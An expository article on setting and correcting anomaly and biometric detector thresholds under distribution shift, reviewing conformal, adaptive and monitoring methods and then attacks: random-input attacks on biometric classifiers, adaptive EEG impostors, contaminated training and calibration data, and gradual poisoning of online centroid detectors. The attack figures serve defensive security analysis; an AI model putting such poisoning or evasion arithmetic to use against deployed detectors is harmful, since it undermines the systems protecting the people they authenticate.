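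Training and test data can also come from different times. Kumar, Kundu and Phoha (2018), in *Continuous Authentication Using One-class Classifiers and their Fusion*, used phone and watch sensors to recognise people by how they walked or swiped, and took training and test data from separate sessions. For one dataset of 18 people, the sessions were two to three days apart. The researchers trained a one-class SVM and three other detectors on genuine samples and tested them on samples from other users. With enough training data, these detectors performed nearly as well as most of the eight classifiers that also trained on impostor samples. But the researchers tuned most methods for the lowest error rates, so the comparison does not show what an attack-free protocol would achieve. Some datasets were also very small. With 16 genuine scores per person, the calibration rule cannot guarantee an average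 FRR below 1/17, or about 6%.

*Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) follows typists for longer, covering eight weeks and 40 words and passwords, from "action" to strings full of symbols. It groups trials by the time since enrolment, with 352,560 impostor trials at the shortest gap and 40,323 at the longest. Even 40,323 trials would be enough to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 if no impostor succeeded and the trials were independent, but trials that share typists are not independent.

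### Why the failure is silent

A change in impostors may go unnoticed, whereas drift in genuine inputs gets legitimate users rejected, and they complain. In the running example, moving the attack scores from N(3,1) to N(2,1) raises the FAR from 25% to 63%. The genuine scores have not moved, so the FRR is still exactly 1%, and a fresh calibration set would give the same threshold. New speech generators, a new group of impostors or deliberate imitation could cause this kind of change.

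An operator can learn very little from the total number of rejections. Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs are attacks. Before the change, the detector rejects 9,990 genuine inputs and 750 attacks, or 10,740 in all. Afterwards it rejects as many genuine inputs but only 372 attacks, or 10,362 in all. An operator could notice the drop of 378, but a fall in the FRR from 1% to 0.96% would cause a similar drop. With 10,000 inputs and ten attacks, the expected number of rejections falls only from about 107 to 104, well within the random variation of about ten.

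Checking accepted inputs by hand would expose the change only slowly. The larger stream had about 989,000 accepted inputs both before and after the change, but the number of attacks among them rose from 250 to 628. A random check of 1,000 accepted inputs would find an average of 0.25 attacks before the change and 0.63 after it, so most checks would find none in either case.

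## Can a threshold be corrected after deployment without labels?

Once a detector is deployed, its operator has recent inputs from the place where it runs, which its designer did not have. These inputs are unlabelled, so the operator doesn't know which are genuine. Several methods adjust the threshold without labels, and they differ in how much they assume about the inputs.

### A moving quantile of recent scores

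The simplest method is the percentile rule from the speech study, which treats all scores in a recent window as genuine and sets the threshold at their 1 − α quantile. If nearly all of them are genuine, the threshold adapts quickly to a shift. Suppose every genuine score in the running example rises by 1, so that the frozen threshold rejects 9.2% of genuine inputs. Under the percentile rule, the FRR falls to 5.6% once post-shift scores fill a tenth of the window, and to 1.9% once they fill half. A shorter window adapts sooner, but its 99th percentile depends on fewer scores, so the FRR varies more.

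Attacks in the stream put a ceiling on what this rule can catch. Let a share π of the stream be attacks, and let the rule flag a share α of all inputs. Even if every flagged input is an attack, the flagged attacks make up only a share α of the stream, so

share of attacks caught ≤ α/π

With α = 1% and π = 5%, the rule can catch at most 20% of attacks, however good the detector is. The speech detector of Niekurzak and colleagues caught 17.2% under these conditions. In the running example, with attack scores from N(3,1), the rule raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.85 and catches 19.9% of attacks. Keeping the threshold at 2.33 would catch 75%.

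The ceiling exists because the rule fixes the number of alarms in advance. It raises about 100 alarms per 10,000 inputs with or without a wave of attacks, so the operator can no longer use the alarm count to detect one. A larger α raises the ceiling, but the rule then rejects more genuine inputs when there are no attacks. In the running example, with α = 5% and attacks making up 5% of inputs, the rule catches 77% of attacks at an FRR of 1.2%, but the FRR rises to 5% when the attacks stop.

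If rejected inputs are left out of the window to keep attacks from raising the threshold, the FRR rises even when the genuine data does not change. Each time the window refills, it is missing the genuine scores above the current threshold, so the new 99th percentile is lower. The FRR climbs from 1% to about 2% after the first refill, about 3% after the second, and 10.5% after the tenth.

### Re-anchoring on the median

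The median rule that Niekurzak and colleagues tested is sturdier. If m and MAD are the median and median absolute deviation of the calibration scores, and m′ and MAD′ are those of the stream, the new threshold is

t′ = m′ + (t − m) × MAD′/MAD

The median tolerates a minority of anomalies because it depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If a share π of the stream consists of attacks with arbitrarily high scores, the median of the mixture is the 0.5/(1 − π) quantile of the genuine scores. At π = 5% this is the 52.6th percentile, which is only 0.07 standard deviations above the genuine median if genuine scores are normally distributed.

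These are the results for the running example when genuine scores have not shifted and the target is 1%:

| Attacks in the stream | Caught, frozen threshold | Caught, moving quantile | Caught, median rule | FRR, median rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 1% |
| 5% | 75% | 20% | 68% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | 58% | 0.26% |
| 25% | 75% | 4% | 18% | 0.004% |

Without a shift, the frozen threshold is best. If every genuine and attack score rises by 1, the two rules that move the threshold give the same results as in the table, but the frozen threshold rejects 9.2% of genuine inputs.

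The median rule assumes that a shift moves and stretches the genuine scores without changing the shape of their upper tail. Suppose instead that 5% of the stream consists of genuine inputs from a new condition, with scores that follow N(3,1). This stream has the same score distribution as the one with 5% attacks, so the median rule again sets its threshold at 2.54. Here that threshold rejects 3.9% of genuine inputs, while the moving quantile holds the FRR at 1%. The median rule is therefore better if the high-scoring minority are attacks, and the moving quantile is better if they are genuine, but operators cannot determine which is true from unlabelled scores, however many they collect.

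### Weighting the calibration samples

The operator can use more than the scores. If genuine inputs have the same kinds as before in new proportions, the old calibration samples are still useful, but some should count for more. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to do this. The weight of an input is the density ratio

w(x) = density of x in deployment / density of x in calibration

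and the weighted p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = [w(x) + Σᵢ w(xᵢ) over calibration samples with s(xᵢ) ≥ s(x)] / [w(x) + Σᵢ w(xᵢ)]

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. If a kind of input has become twice as common, each calibration sample of that kind counts twice, so the weighted scores resemble scores from deployment. Rejecting inputs with p(x) ≤ α then keeps the average FRR at or below α.

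Suppose a pump has 900 calibration recordings at low speed and 100 at high speed, and the highest scores all come from high speed. An ordinary 1% threshold is the tenth-highest score, which a new high-speed recording exceeds 9.9% of the time. If the pump later runs at each speed half the time, the FRR rises to 5%. The correction weights each calibration recording by its speed's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for low speed and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for high speed. These weights add up to 1,000. A new high-speed recording has a weighted p-value of at most 1% only if no more than one calibration score is at or above its own. This happens 2% of the time (2/101), so the overall FRR returns to 1%.

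Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on prediction intervals for the noise of aircraft wings, using 1,503 records and 5,000 random splits. The intervals were meant to miss 10% of outcomes. They missed 9.8% without a shift and 17.8% after the researchers resampled the test records to favour some operating conditions. Weighting with the true density ratio reduced the 17.8% to 9.2%.

Weighting makes the threshold estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted samples largely determine it. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ², which is 360 for the 1,000 pump recordings. This average measure can be a better guide than the worst-case weight. In Pournaderi's example, a rare subgroup becomes 21 times as common, but the effective sample size is still 83% of the original.

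Weighting calibration samples cannot correct for conditions missing from the calibration set. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* states that every input possible in deployment must also have been possible during calibration. If the pump starts running at a third speed, the density ratio at that speed is infinite and there are no samples to weight. Operators who compute weights from a few known features, such as speed, must also assume that recordings at a given speed sound the same as before.

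The density ratio is unknown in practice, so Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability q of coming from deployment, its weight is q/(1 − q) times the ratio of the number of calibration inputs to the number of deployment inputs.

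The deployment inputs may include attacks, and the classifier cannot tell an attack from a new kind of genuine input. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 deployment inputs, and 50 of the deployment inputs are near-identical attacks in a region that holds a single calibration input. An accurate classifier gives that region a weight of about 50. Each input's own weight is included in the numerator of its p-value, so no attack there can have a p-value below about 50/1,049, or 4.8%, and the detector accepts them all at a 1% target. Hennhöfer and Preisach clip weights outside the 5th and 95th percentiles, which limits this effect but also limits the correction for large genuine shifts.

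The same floor on p-values can disable a detector with a small calibration set even without such clusters. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested weighted and unweighted procedures on nine benchmark datasets with 106 to 5,461 genuine samples, about 5% anomalies in the test data and a target of at most 10% false alarms among the flagged inputs. On a set of 178 samples from breast cancer diagnosis, the unweighted procedure found 28% of the anomalies and the weighted one found none. The weighted procedure found nothing on five of the nine datasets. The researchers split each dataset at random, so the genuine inputs had not shifted. The results therefore show how many detections weighting can lose, but not whether it helps under shift.

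Their remedy is to smooth the weighted scores into a continuous curve, which has no smallest p-value. On the breast cancer data, this found 35% of the anomalies, and an average of 9.5% of the flagged inputs were false alarms. On a satellite dataset, the share of false alarms was 11.2%. Smoothing also replaces the finite-sample guarantee with one that holds only as the calibration set grows. The researchers used labelled anomalies to choose the underlying detector in each trial, so the full procedure is not attack-free.

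### Adaptive conformal inference

Weighting needs a description of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace that description with feedback. Their method adjusts the nominal error rate after every decision:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

α is the target rate, αₜ is the rate used at step t, and γ is the step size. For a detector, errₜ is 1 if it rejected a genuine input and 0 if it accepted one. The threshold at step t is the calibration score that corresponds to a target rate of αₜ.

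Let α = 1%, γ = 0.005 and n = 999, and start at α₁ = 1%, where the threshold is the 990th calibration score. If the detector rejects a genuine input, then

α₂ = 0.01 + 0.005 × (0.01 − 1) = 0.00505

and the threshold rises to the 995th score. If it accepts the input instead, α₂ is 0.01005 and the threshold stays where it is. It takes 99 accepted inputs to undo one rejection, which is the ratio that a 1% target implies.

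A second rejection immediately after the first lowers α₃ to 0.0001. No calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold for that target, so the detector accepts everything, including attacks, until it has processed 18 more genuine inputs. Gibbs and Candès chose γ = 0.005 for a target of 10%, which is a large step for a 1% target. With a step of 0.0005, a rejection would lower αₜ only from 1% to 0.95%, but the threshold would adapt to a shift more slowly.

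The guarantee holds for any sequence of data at all. The rule keeps αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ, because a negative αₜ makes the detector accept everything, which pushes αₜ back up, and an αₜ above 1 has the opposite effect. Adding up the updates over T steps then gives

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

In the example, the right-hand side is 199/T, so guaranteeing an average FRR within one percentage point of the target takes about 20,000 genuine inputs, and within a tenth of a point about 200,000. The bound covers only the average, so a detector that accepted every input for 99 days and rejected every input on the hundredth would meet a 1% target.

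Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily forecasts of how much share prices would swing, with intervals that should miss 10% of outcomes. They examined 12 stocks and showed four on which a fixed rate clearly failed. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's error rate stayed within the range expected if each interval missed independently with 10% probability. With the fixed rate, intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis.

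A detector's operator may never learn whether a rejected input was genuine, whereas a forecaster learns the true outcome the next day. Setting errₜ = 1 for every rejection would remove the need for labels, but it would also push the overall rejection rate towards α, which would again cap the detection rate at α/π.

Partial feedback is nearly enough. Suppose someone investigates every alarm, the rule skips the rejections that turn out to be attacks, and it counts every accepted input as genuine. In the long run, the number of genuine rejections is α times the number of updates, so

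FRR = α × [1 + π × FAR/(1 − π)]

With 5% attacks and a FAR of 25%, the FRR is 1.013% instead of 1%. An operator who already investigates alarms can therefore keep the FRR close to 1% without checking any accepted inputs. The FAR at that threshold still depends on how well the detector's ranking separates attacks from genuine inputs.

### Raising an alarm instead of moving the threshold

An operator may prefer to leave the threshold alone and find out when it has stopped working. The difficulty is that checking the error rate again and again eventually produces a bad-looking stretch by chance. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid this with a test in the form of a bet. Let ε be the highest tolerable error rate, and let zᵢ be 1 if decision i was wrong and 0 if it was right. Starting from a wealth of 1, the monitor computes

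Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε))

The stake λᵢ may depend only on earlier outcomes. With ε = 10% and a constant stake of 2, each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of decisions are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If fewer are wrong, it is below 1. Statisticians call a process that does not grow on average a supermartingale. If a supermartingale starts at 1 and is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

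The monitor therefore raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/δ. For δ = 10%, three errors in a row are enough. If the true error rate is 30%, Mₜ typically takes about 15 decisions to reach 10. As long as the error rate stays within the limit, the chance of any false alarm over the life of the system is at most 10%, however often the operator checks.

Timans and colleagues tested this on an outlier detector that should accept photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and reject photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The score was the uncertainty of a classifier trained on the animal and vehicle photographs. They counted both false rejections and false acceptances as errors, with ε = 10% and δ = 10%. Over 1,500 steps, they raised the share of house numbers by five percentage points every 200 steps and monitored a range of thresholds at once. The delay is the number of steps between a threshold's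 true error exceeding the limit and the alarm, averaged over thresholds and 50 runs. The comparison method raises an alarm as soon as the observed average error exceeds 10%.

| Inputs per step | Errors counted | Delay, observed average | Thresholds with too many false alarms | Delay, betting monitor | Thresholds with too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all so far | 408 steps | 4% | 563 steps | 0% |
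| 1 | last 50 steps | 77 steps | 71% | 349 steps | 0% |
| 50 | last 50 steps | 74 steps | 0% | 131 steps | 0% |

The betting monitor was slower in every setting because it controls false alarms. Larger batches shortened its delay in steps but not in labels, since 131 steps of 50 inputs use 6,550 labels. When the stream switched abruptly to only house numbers, with one input per step, the delay was 91 steps. Most of that delay came from a 100-step warm-up in which no monitor could raise an alarm.

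If the false rejection limit is 1%, a monitor with well-chosen stakes would need only five or six inputs known to be genuine to detect a jump in the false rejection rate to 20%, like the speech detector's. It would need about 590 to detect a rise to 2%.

All of this assumes that the true label arrives after each decision. Timans and colleagues mention a quantile test by Amoukou and colleagues and an entropy test by Bar and colleagues as possible starting points for monitoring without labels. A cruder method is to count every rejection as an error. If the operator is sure that attacks make up at most 1% of inputs and the FRR should be at most 1%, no more than 2% of inputs should be rejected. A monitor with ε = 2% then needs no labels. An alarm means that either the FRR or the share of attacks has passed its limit, but it doesn't show which. The monitor also misses any rise in the FAR, because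 attacks that get through produce no rejections.

### Updating the model of genuine inputs

Moving a threshold cannot repair a damaged ranking. Repairing it requires updating the detector on recent genuine inputs, and without labels, we can only guess which inputs are genuine. One option is to use the inputs the detector accepts, as M2N2, a 2024 method for sensor data, does when it retrains the whole detector. However, the detector already handles those inputs well, and the genuine inputs that would improve it most are among those it wrongly rejects.

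Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *CANDI*, try to find them. Their detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs short windows of readings from many sensors, with the average squared error as the anomaly score. The method chooses what to learn from in these steps:

1. Set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores of genuine validation windows, and keep the compressed representations of the validation windows above it. These are known false alarms.
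2. When the detector rejects a new window, compute the Mahalanobis distance from its representation to the nearest known false alarm.
3. If the squared distance is below the 5th percentile of the matching chi-square distribution, treat the window as a probable false alarm and learn from it.
4. Learn also from accepted windows whose representations lie close to those of validation windows with middling scores.

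The method leaves the autoencoder unchanged and trains only two small modules, which adjust the autoencoder's input and output. This keeps the compressed representations stable, so the distances in step 2 remain meaningful. When Kim and colleagues updated the whole autoencoder with the same selected windows, the F1 on data from a water treatment testbed (SWaT) was 22%, compared with 29% for the detector with no updates.

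They tested the method on SWaT and on server machines from a dataset called SMD, choosing machines whose normal behaviour had clearly shifted. These are the results with the threshold set to reject 5% of validation windows:

| Data | AUC, no update | AUC, M2N2 | AUC, CANDI | F1, no update | F1, M2N2 | F1, CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 82.7% | 89.1% | 88.8% | 29.1% | 63.6% | 62.4% |
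| SMD 1-7 | 88.3% | 88.6% | 92.2% | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| SMD 1-8 | 71.9% | 77.2% | 86.7% | 9.2% | 11.5% | 21.3% |
| SMD 2-1 | 64.8% | 68.3% | 78.0% | 27.3% | 30.9% | 32.7% |
| SMD 2-4 | 82.1% | 82.8% | 89.9% | 31.6% | 31.1% | 51.2% |
| SMD 3-2 | 45.1% | 64.0% | 71.7% | 24.7% | 19.4% | 26.2% |

CANDI improved the ranking on every machine, but it improved the F1, which depends on the threshold, much less consistently. On SMD 3-2, updates raised the AUC from 45.1%, which is worse than chance, to 71.7%. With a stricter threshold that rejects 0.5% of validation windows, the F1 on that machine was 1.7% with or without updates. The threshold still came from validation windows recorded before the shift.

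Some of the windows that CANDI treated as false alarms were real anomalies, even though nobody was trying to exploit the updates. These made up 497 of the 4,332 rejected windows it learned from on SMD 1-8 (11%) and 76 of the 310 on SMD 2-1 (25%). Counting accepted windows as well, CANDI learned from 675 of the 943 anomalous windows in SMD 1-8 (72%). The AUC still rose, probably because genuine windows outnumbered anomalous ones by about 28 to 1 in the training material. A fault that lasted for weeks could change that ratio enough for the detector to learn to reconstruct the fault.

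A detector that was also trained on labelled attacks can estimate labels more directly. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) trains an autoencoder on labelled normal and malicious traffic so that normal records have similar representations. It then fits one normal distribution to the similarity scores of each class and gives a new record the label of the class under which its score is more likely. If a statistical test finds a shift between the old and new scores, an optimiser picks a small set of old and new records that together reproduce the new distribution. The system retrains a copy of the detector on that set, with a penalty for changing which records the original treated as similar, to stop the copy from forgetting older traffic.

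They trained one version on traffic recorded at Kyoto University in 2007, adapted it to traffic from 2011 and tested it on the years 2011 to 2014. They adapted another from a 2017 dataset of simulated attacks to one from 2019. Across the experiments, F1 was up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's, an earlier method that learns only from normal traffic and needs people to check the new samples. The 2019 data provide little evidence on new normal traffic, because only 26,745 of the 4.3 million records were normal. The researchers added synthetic normal records to match the 2017 class balance, and these made up 98% of the normal records.

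A detector that retrains on its own labels can also reinforce its mistakes. If a new but harmless application produces traffic that resembles an old attack, the detector labels it malicious, and retraining moves the representation of that traffic further from normal traffic. This raises the FRR, whereas CANDI's errors, which come from learning anomalies as normal, would raise the FAR.

Any update to the model changes its scores, so the old calibration scores no longer apply. An operator can rescore the old calibration samples with the new model, but those samples still reflect the old conditions. With 299 recent inputs confirmed as genuine, the operator could again certify an FRR of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

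## What happens when attackers adapt to the detector or contaminate its data?

Outsiders have some influence over any detector that learns from recent inputs. An adaptive attacker changes inputs in response to what the detector accepts. Some attackers can also slip attack samples into the data an operator uses to train, calibrate or update the detector. The damage depends on what the attacker can see and change, and on which assumption fails as a result.

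### The average FAR as a measure of an attacker's chances

A FAR measured on zero-effort impostors is the rate at which the system accepts other people's ordinary samples, but an attacker doesn't have to submit ordinary samples. An attacker who can send data straight to the matcher, bypassing the camera or microphone, can send anything, including random numbers.

Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) ran an early test of this in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*. Using recordings of gait, touchscreen swipes, faces and voices, they trained four kinds of two-class classifier on each type of data to verify identity by separating one person's samples from other people's. They then generated a million random feature vectors, with each feature drawn uniformly from its permitted range, and counted how many each model accepted. The simulated attacker knew only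 the number of features and their range.

One face system, which used a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), had an EER of 3% but accepted 78% of the random inputs, so an attacker would need 1.3 attempts on average. In 9 of the 16 combinations of classifier and biometric, the system accepted random inputs at a higher rate than the EER. The random forest for voices accepted only 1% of random inputs on average across users, but nearly all of them for one user.

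Both figures for the face system are valid FARs, but for different populations of anomalies. People's samples fill a tiny part of the feature space. Zhao and colleagues estimated that one person's face samples cover about 10⁻⁹⁸ of it and other people's about 10⁻⁵⁵. Training penalises a classifier only for errors on the training samples, so how it labels the rest of the space doesn't affect its training loss. Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 1, the user's values lie between 0.1 and 0.2, and everyone else's lie between 0.6 and 0.8. A boundary at 0.4 makes no errors on people's samples, but it accepts 40% of uniformly random inputs.

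The proposed defence fills some of the empty space. Zhao and colleagues added random noise vectors to the training data as extra impostors, much as Tax and Duin used artificial outliers. These are some of the results:

| System | EER before | Random inputs accepted before | EER after | Random inputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, random forest | 3% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| Face, linear SVM | 5% | 15% | 6.5% | 11% |
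| Gait, Gaussian SVM | 14% | 18% | 14% | 4% |
| Swipes, linear SVM | 32.5% | 49% | 34% | 1% |
| Swipes, neural network | 32.5% | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |

The EER rose in only three of the 16 combinations, so the defence usually left genuine users no worse off. It did much less against random raw inputs, such as images made of random pixels. The linear face model accepted 12% of these before the defence and 14% after it, because the network that extracts face features maps random images to a small region that the noise vectors missed. Adding such images to the impostor training data reduced the rate to 0%.

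One-class detectors with a Gaussian kernel should resist random inputs better, because they reject whatever is far from the genuine samples. Zhao and colleagues did not test such detectors, but they tested a matcher on artificial data that compares each input with the user's average sample. It accepted almost no random inputs, though its EER was higher than those of the classifiers. Later work on this kind of matcher shows that rejecting random inputs is not enough to make a system secure.

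### Impostors who learn from rejections

Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, studied systems that recognise people by electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In two of their six public datasets, people watched a rapid series of images or letters. In two others they imagined moving a hand, and in the last two they rested, with their eyes open in some recordings and closed in others. The main system summarised how the signals at different electrodes varied together in each new recording and compared the result with the claimed user's average.

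The system set its threshold at a percentile of the genuine similarity scores, from the 5th to the 25th. Higher scores indicate a genuine input, so a threshold at the 10th percentile targets a false rejection rate (FRR) of 10%. The attacker had a recording of somebody else's brain activity and saw only whether the system accepted each attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, a program chose among eight kinds of alteration, favouring those that had worked and changed the recording least.

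| Threshold (percentile of genuine scores) | Attacks accepted, visual task | Attacks accepted, resting |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 20–24% | 88–93% |
| 10th | 14–16% | 76–86% |
| 15th | 10–13% | 67–81% |
| 20th | 7–10% | 57–76% |
| 25th | 4–8% | 52–70% |

At the 10th percentile, the system accepted 0% and 5.4% of attacks on the two datasets of imagined movement.

The resting systems failed even without an attack. At the 10th percentile they accepted 81% to 90% of unaltered impostor recordings, slightly more than they accepted from the attack program, which had to alter every recording. Their EERs were between 34% and 49%, so no threshold could have made them usable. After some processing to match formats, they also accepted 46% of recordings made during a different task. But they rejected every recording to which the program had added random noise, so a test with random inputs would probably have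 missed the weakness. The random forest for faces had the opposite fault.

Learning did help the attacker in the visual task. Unaltered impostor recordings passed 10.3% and 11.1% of the time on the two datasets, while altered ones passed 13.5% and 16.2% of the time. The averages for altered recordings understate the risk, presumably because they include the program's attempts with alterations that did not work. The most successful kind of alteration passed 18% of the time on one dataset and 34% on the other.

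A stricter threshold lowers these rates but rejects more genuine attempts. A threshold at the 25th percentile is meant to reject a quarter of them, and the real figure may be higher. With a 10% target, the measured FRRs in the visual task were 24% and 17%. Tapal and Bagley used the same recordings to compute each user's average and set the threshold, and one of these datasets had only 17 such recordings per person.

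When the researchers compared recordings from a later session with an average from the first, the system based on imagined movement still accepted only 5.5% of attacks, about the same as within one session. But the equal error rate rose from 7.6% to 35.4%, so a threshold that kept out nearly all attackers probably also rejected more than a third of genuine attempts.

A low FAR against one adaptive attacker is weak evidence of a low FAR against another. On the visual task, with a linear SVM in place of the original matcher, the program that chose among eight alterations succeeded only about 1% of the time, while two neural networks trained to produce alterations succeeded 19% to 20% of the time. Against the original matcher, the same networks succeeded 0% to 3% of the time, less often than the simpler program. Success rates also varied greatly between the 15 to 20 people in each dataset.

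For the visual task, Tapal and Bagley propose showing a new sequence of images at each login and checking that the brain responds at the right moments, so that an old recording fails. They did not build this defence. Every genuine user would have to sit through the sequence each time, and the defence cannot help a resting system, which shows the user nothing to respond to.

### Attacks hidden among the genuine samples

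Attack samples can also do harm before deployment if they get into the training data. According to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025), training sets often contain undetected anomalies because nobody knows in advance what the anomalies look like. An attacker who can contribute data may add some on purpose.

The parameter ν lets a one-class SVM or SVDD tolerate some of this contamination. At most νN of the N training samples can lie outside the boundary, so with ν = 5% the detector can leave out a few stray anomalies that look unlike everything else. But training has no labels marking the anomalies, so the detector leaves out the samples that fit worst with the rest. Those may be unusual genuine samples, while an attack sample that resembles common genuine ones stays inside. The samples left outside still affect the boundary,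 as in the five-point example.

Contamination that forms a tight group is worse. Identical samples are either all inside the boundary or all outside it, and at most νN training samples can be outside. If more than νN are copies of the same attack, the detector must therefore accept that attack. With 1,000 samples and ν = 1%, 11 copies guarantee acceptance, and fewer may be enough with a narrow kernel. Raising ν to 5% increases that number to 51, but if the data are clean, the detector will then reject about 5% of genuine inputs.

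Contamination of the calibration set, by contrast, usually raises the threshold, because anomalies tend to score high. Suppose that 1% of the calibration samples in the running example are attacks from N(3,1) and the target FRR is 1%. The threshold then rises from 2.33 to 2.67, which raises the FAR from 25% to 37%. Genuine users don't notice a problem, because the FRR falls to 0.4%.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved when this happens. If the calibration set contains n₀ genuine samples and n₁ anomalies, and a share F of those anomalies falls at or below the threshold on average, then

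FRR ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

The FRR stays below the target rate α as long as anomalies exceed the threshold more often than α, that is, as long as F < 1 − α. In the example, F is 37% and the bound gives 0.38%, close to the exact rate.

They tested ways of cleaning the calibration set on six image collections, with photographs of animals and vehicles as the genuine class and a target FRR of 1%. The training data had the same share of anomalies as the calibration data. The last two columns show how many more anomalies the detector caught than with the contaminated calibration set.

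| Anomalies in the data | FRR, no cleaning | FRR, highest scores deleted | FRR, 50 samples checked | Extra anomalies caught, perfect cleaning | Extra anomalies caught, 50 samples checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 55% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 96% | 79% |

Deleting the highest-scoring samples without checking them removed genuine samples along with the anomalies, which raised the FRR to as much as 3.6 times the target. Having a person label the 50 highest-scoring samples and removing only the confirmed anomalies recovered most of the lost detection. Labelling 50 random samples and calibrating only on the genuine ones detected no anomalies, because 50 samples are too few to set a threshold for a 1% target.

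These anomalies came from other image collections and were not designed to mislead the detector. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), on searches for new particles, gives three conditions under which the protection can fail: an adversary chooses the contamination, the contaminating samples score low, or they are used to train the score.

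Low-scoring samples do limited harm if they contaminate only the calibration set. Under the multiplicative bound of Barber and colleagues, 5% contamination can raise an FRR of 1% to at most about 1.05%. The harm from contaminated training data has no comparable limit, because that data can change the score and so damage the ranking.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to thresholds that an operator resets from unlabelled inputs. The operator chooses π_max, the largest share of attacks to design for, and sets the threshold so that at most about α(1 − π_max) of all inputs exceed it, with a margin for sampling error. Even if every rejected input is genuine, the FRR is then at most α. This guarantee holds however attacks score, provided their true share stays below π_max, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. The rule gives no limit on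 the FAR, and because it rejects even fewer inputs than a plain moving quantile, it misses more attacks during a wave of them.

Methods that adjust the score from a few new samples may tolerate more contamination. *SPARC* (2026) adapts industrial inspection detectors to new conditions using up to eight images of defect-free products. With up to three of the eight replaced by images of defective products, all seven detectors whose image scores the method affects still ranked images better than without adaptation. Locating defects within an image suffered sooner, and the score for this was 3.5 points worse with four defective images. The images showed ordinary defects, and no attacker had chosen them. The test also measured ranking, so it does not show whether a threshold would hold.

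### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

A detector that updates on what it accepts gives an attacker repeated chances to influence it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such an attacker can get against a simple detector. It accepts an input x if x lies within a radius r of the centre c of its recent data. Every accepted input then moves the centre:

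c′ = c + (x − c)/n

where n is the number of samples in the detector's memory. The attacker knows the detector and its data, can add inputs but not change existing ones, and wants the region to move until it includes an attack that now lies outside.

An accepted input is at most r from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most r/n. After i poisoned inputs, the centre has moved at most i/n radii. If the memory grows with each input instead of staying at n, every new input counts for less than the previous one, and the total is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. For n = 1,000, the attacker needs at least this many poisoned inputs:

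| Distance to move the centre | Fixed memory | Growing memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,413 |

Letting the detector's memory grow protects well only against distant attacks, and it makes the detector just as slow to follow genuine changes. The attacker's progress stayed proportional to the number of poisoned inputs whether the detector discarded the oldest sample, a random one or the one nearest to the new input.

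Kloft and Laskov tested real attacks on web servers, using genuine requests recorded at a research institute and a threshold set for an FRR of 0.1%. They ran attacks from 20 classes against a detector with 250 samples in memory. All of them eventually succeeded, after the attacker replaced at most 35% of the original samples. The attacks started close to the boundary. In a separate measurement with 1,000 samples, the typical attack in each class lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside it.

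The picture changes if genuine inputs keep arriving. Suppose a share π of inputs comes from the attacker, and genuine inputs average out at the original centre. When the centre has moved D radii, the attacker's inputs push it outwards by π/n radii per step on average, and genuine inputs pull it back by (1 − π)D/n. The two balance at

D = π/(1 − π)

With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the centre by 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it a full radius takes half of all traffic. The share needed for the 20 classes of attack ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation of an attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

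This limit assumes that the detector accepts every genuine input. In practice, as the region moves it starts to reject some of them, and the rejected inputs no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on the FRR. If it exceeds α, the system returns to a saved safe state and stops updating. The average displacement is then at most

D ≤ (π + α(1 − π))/((1 − π)(1 − α))

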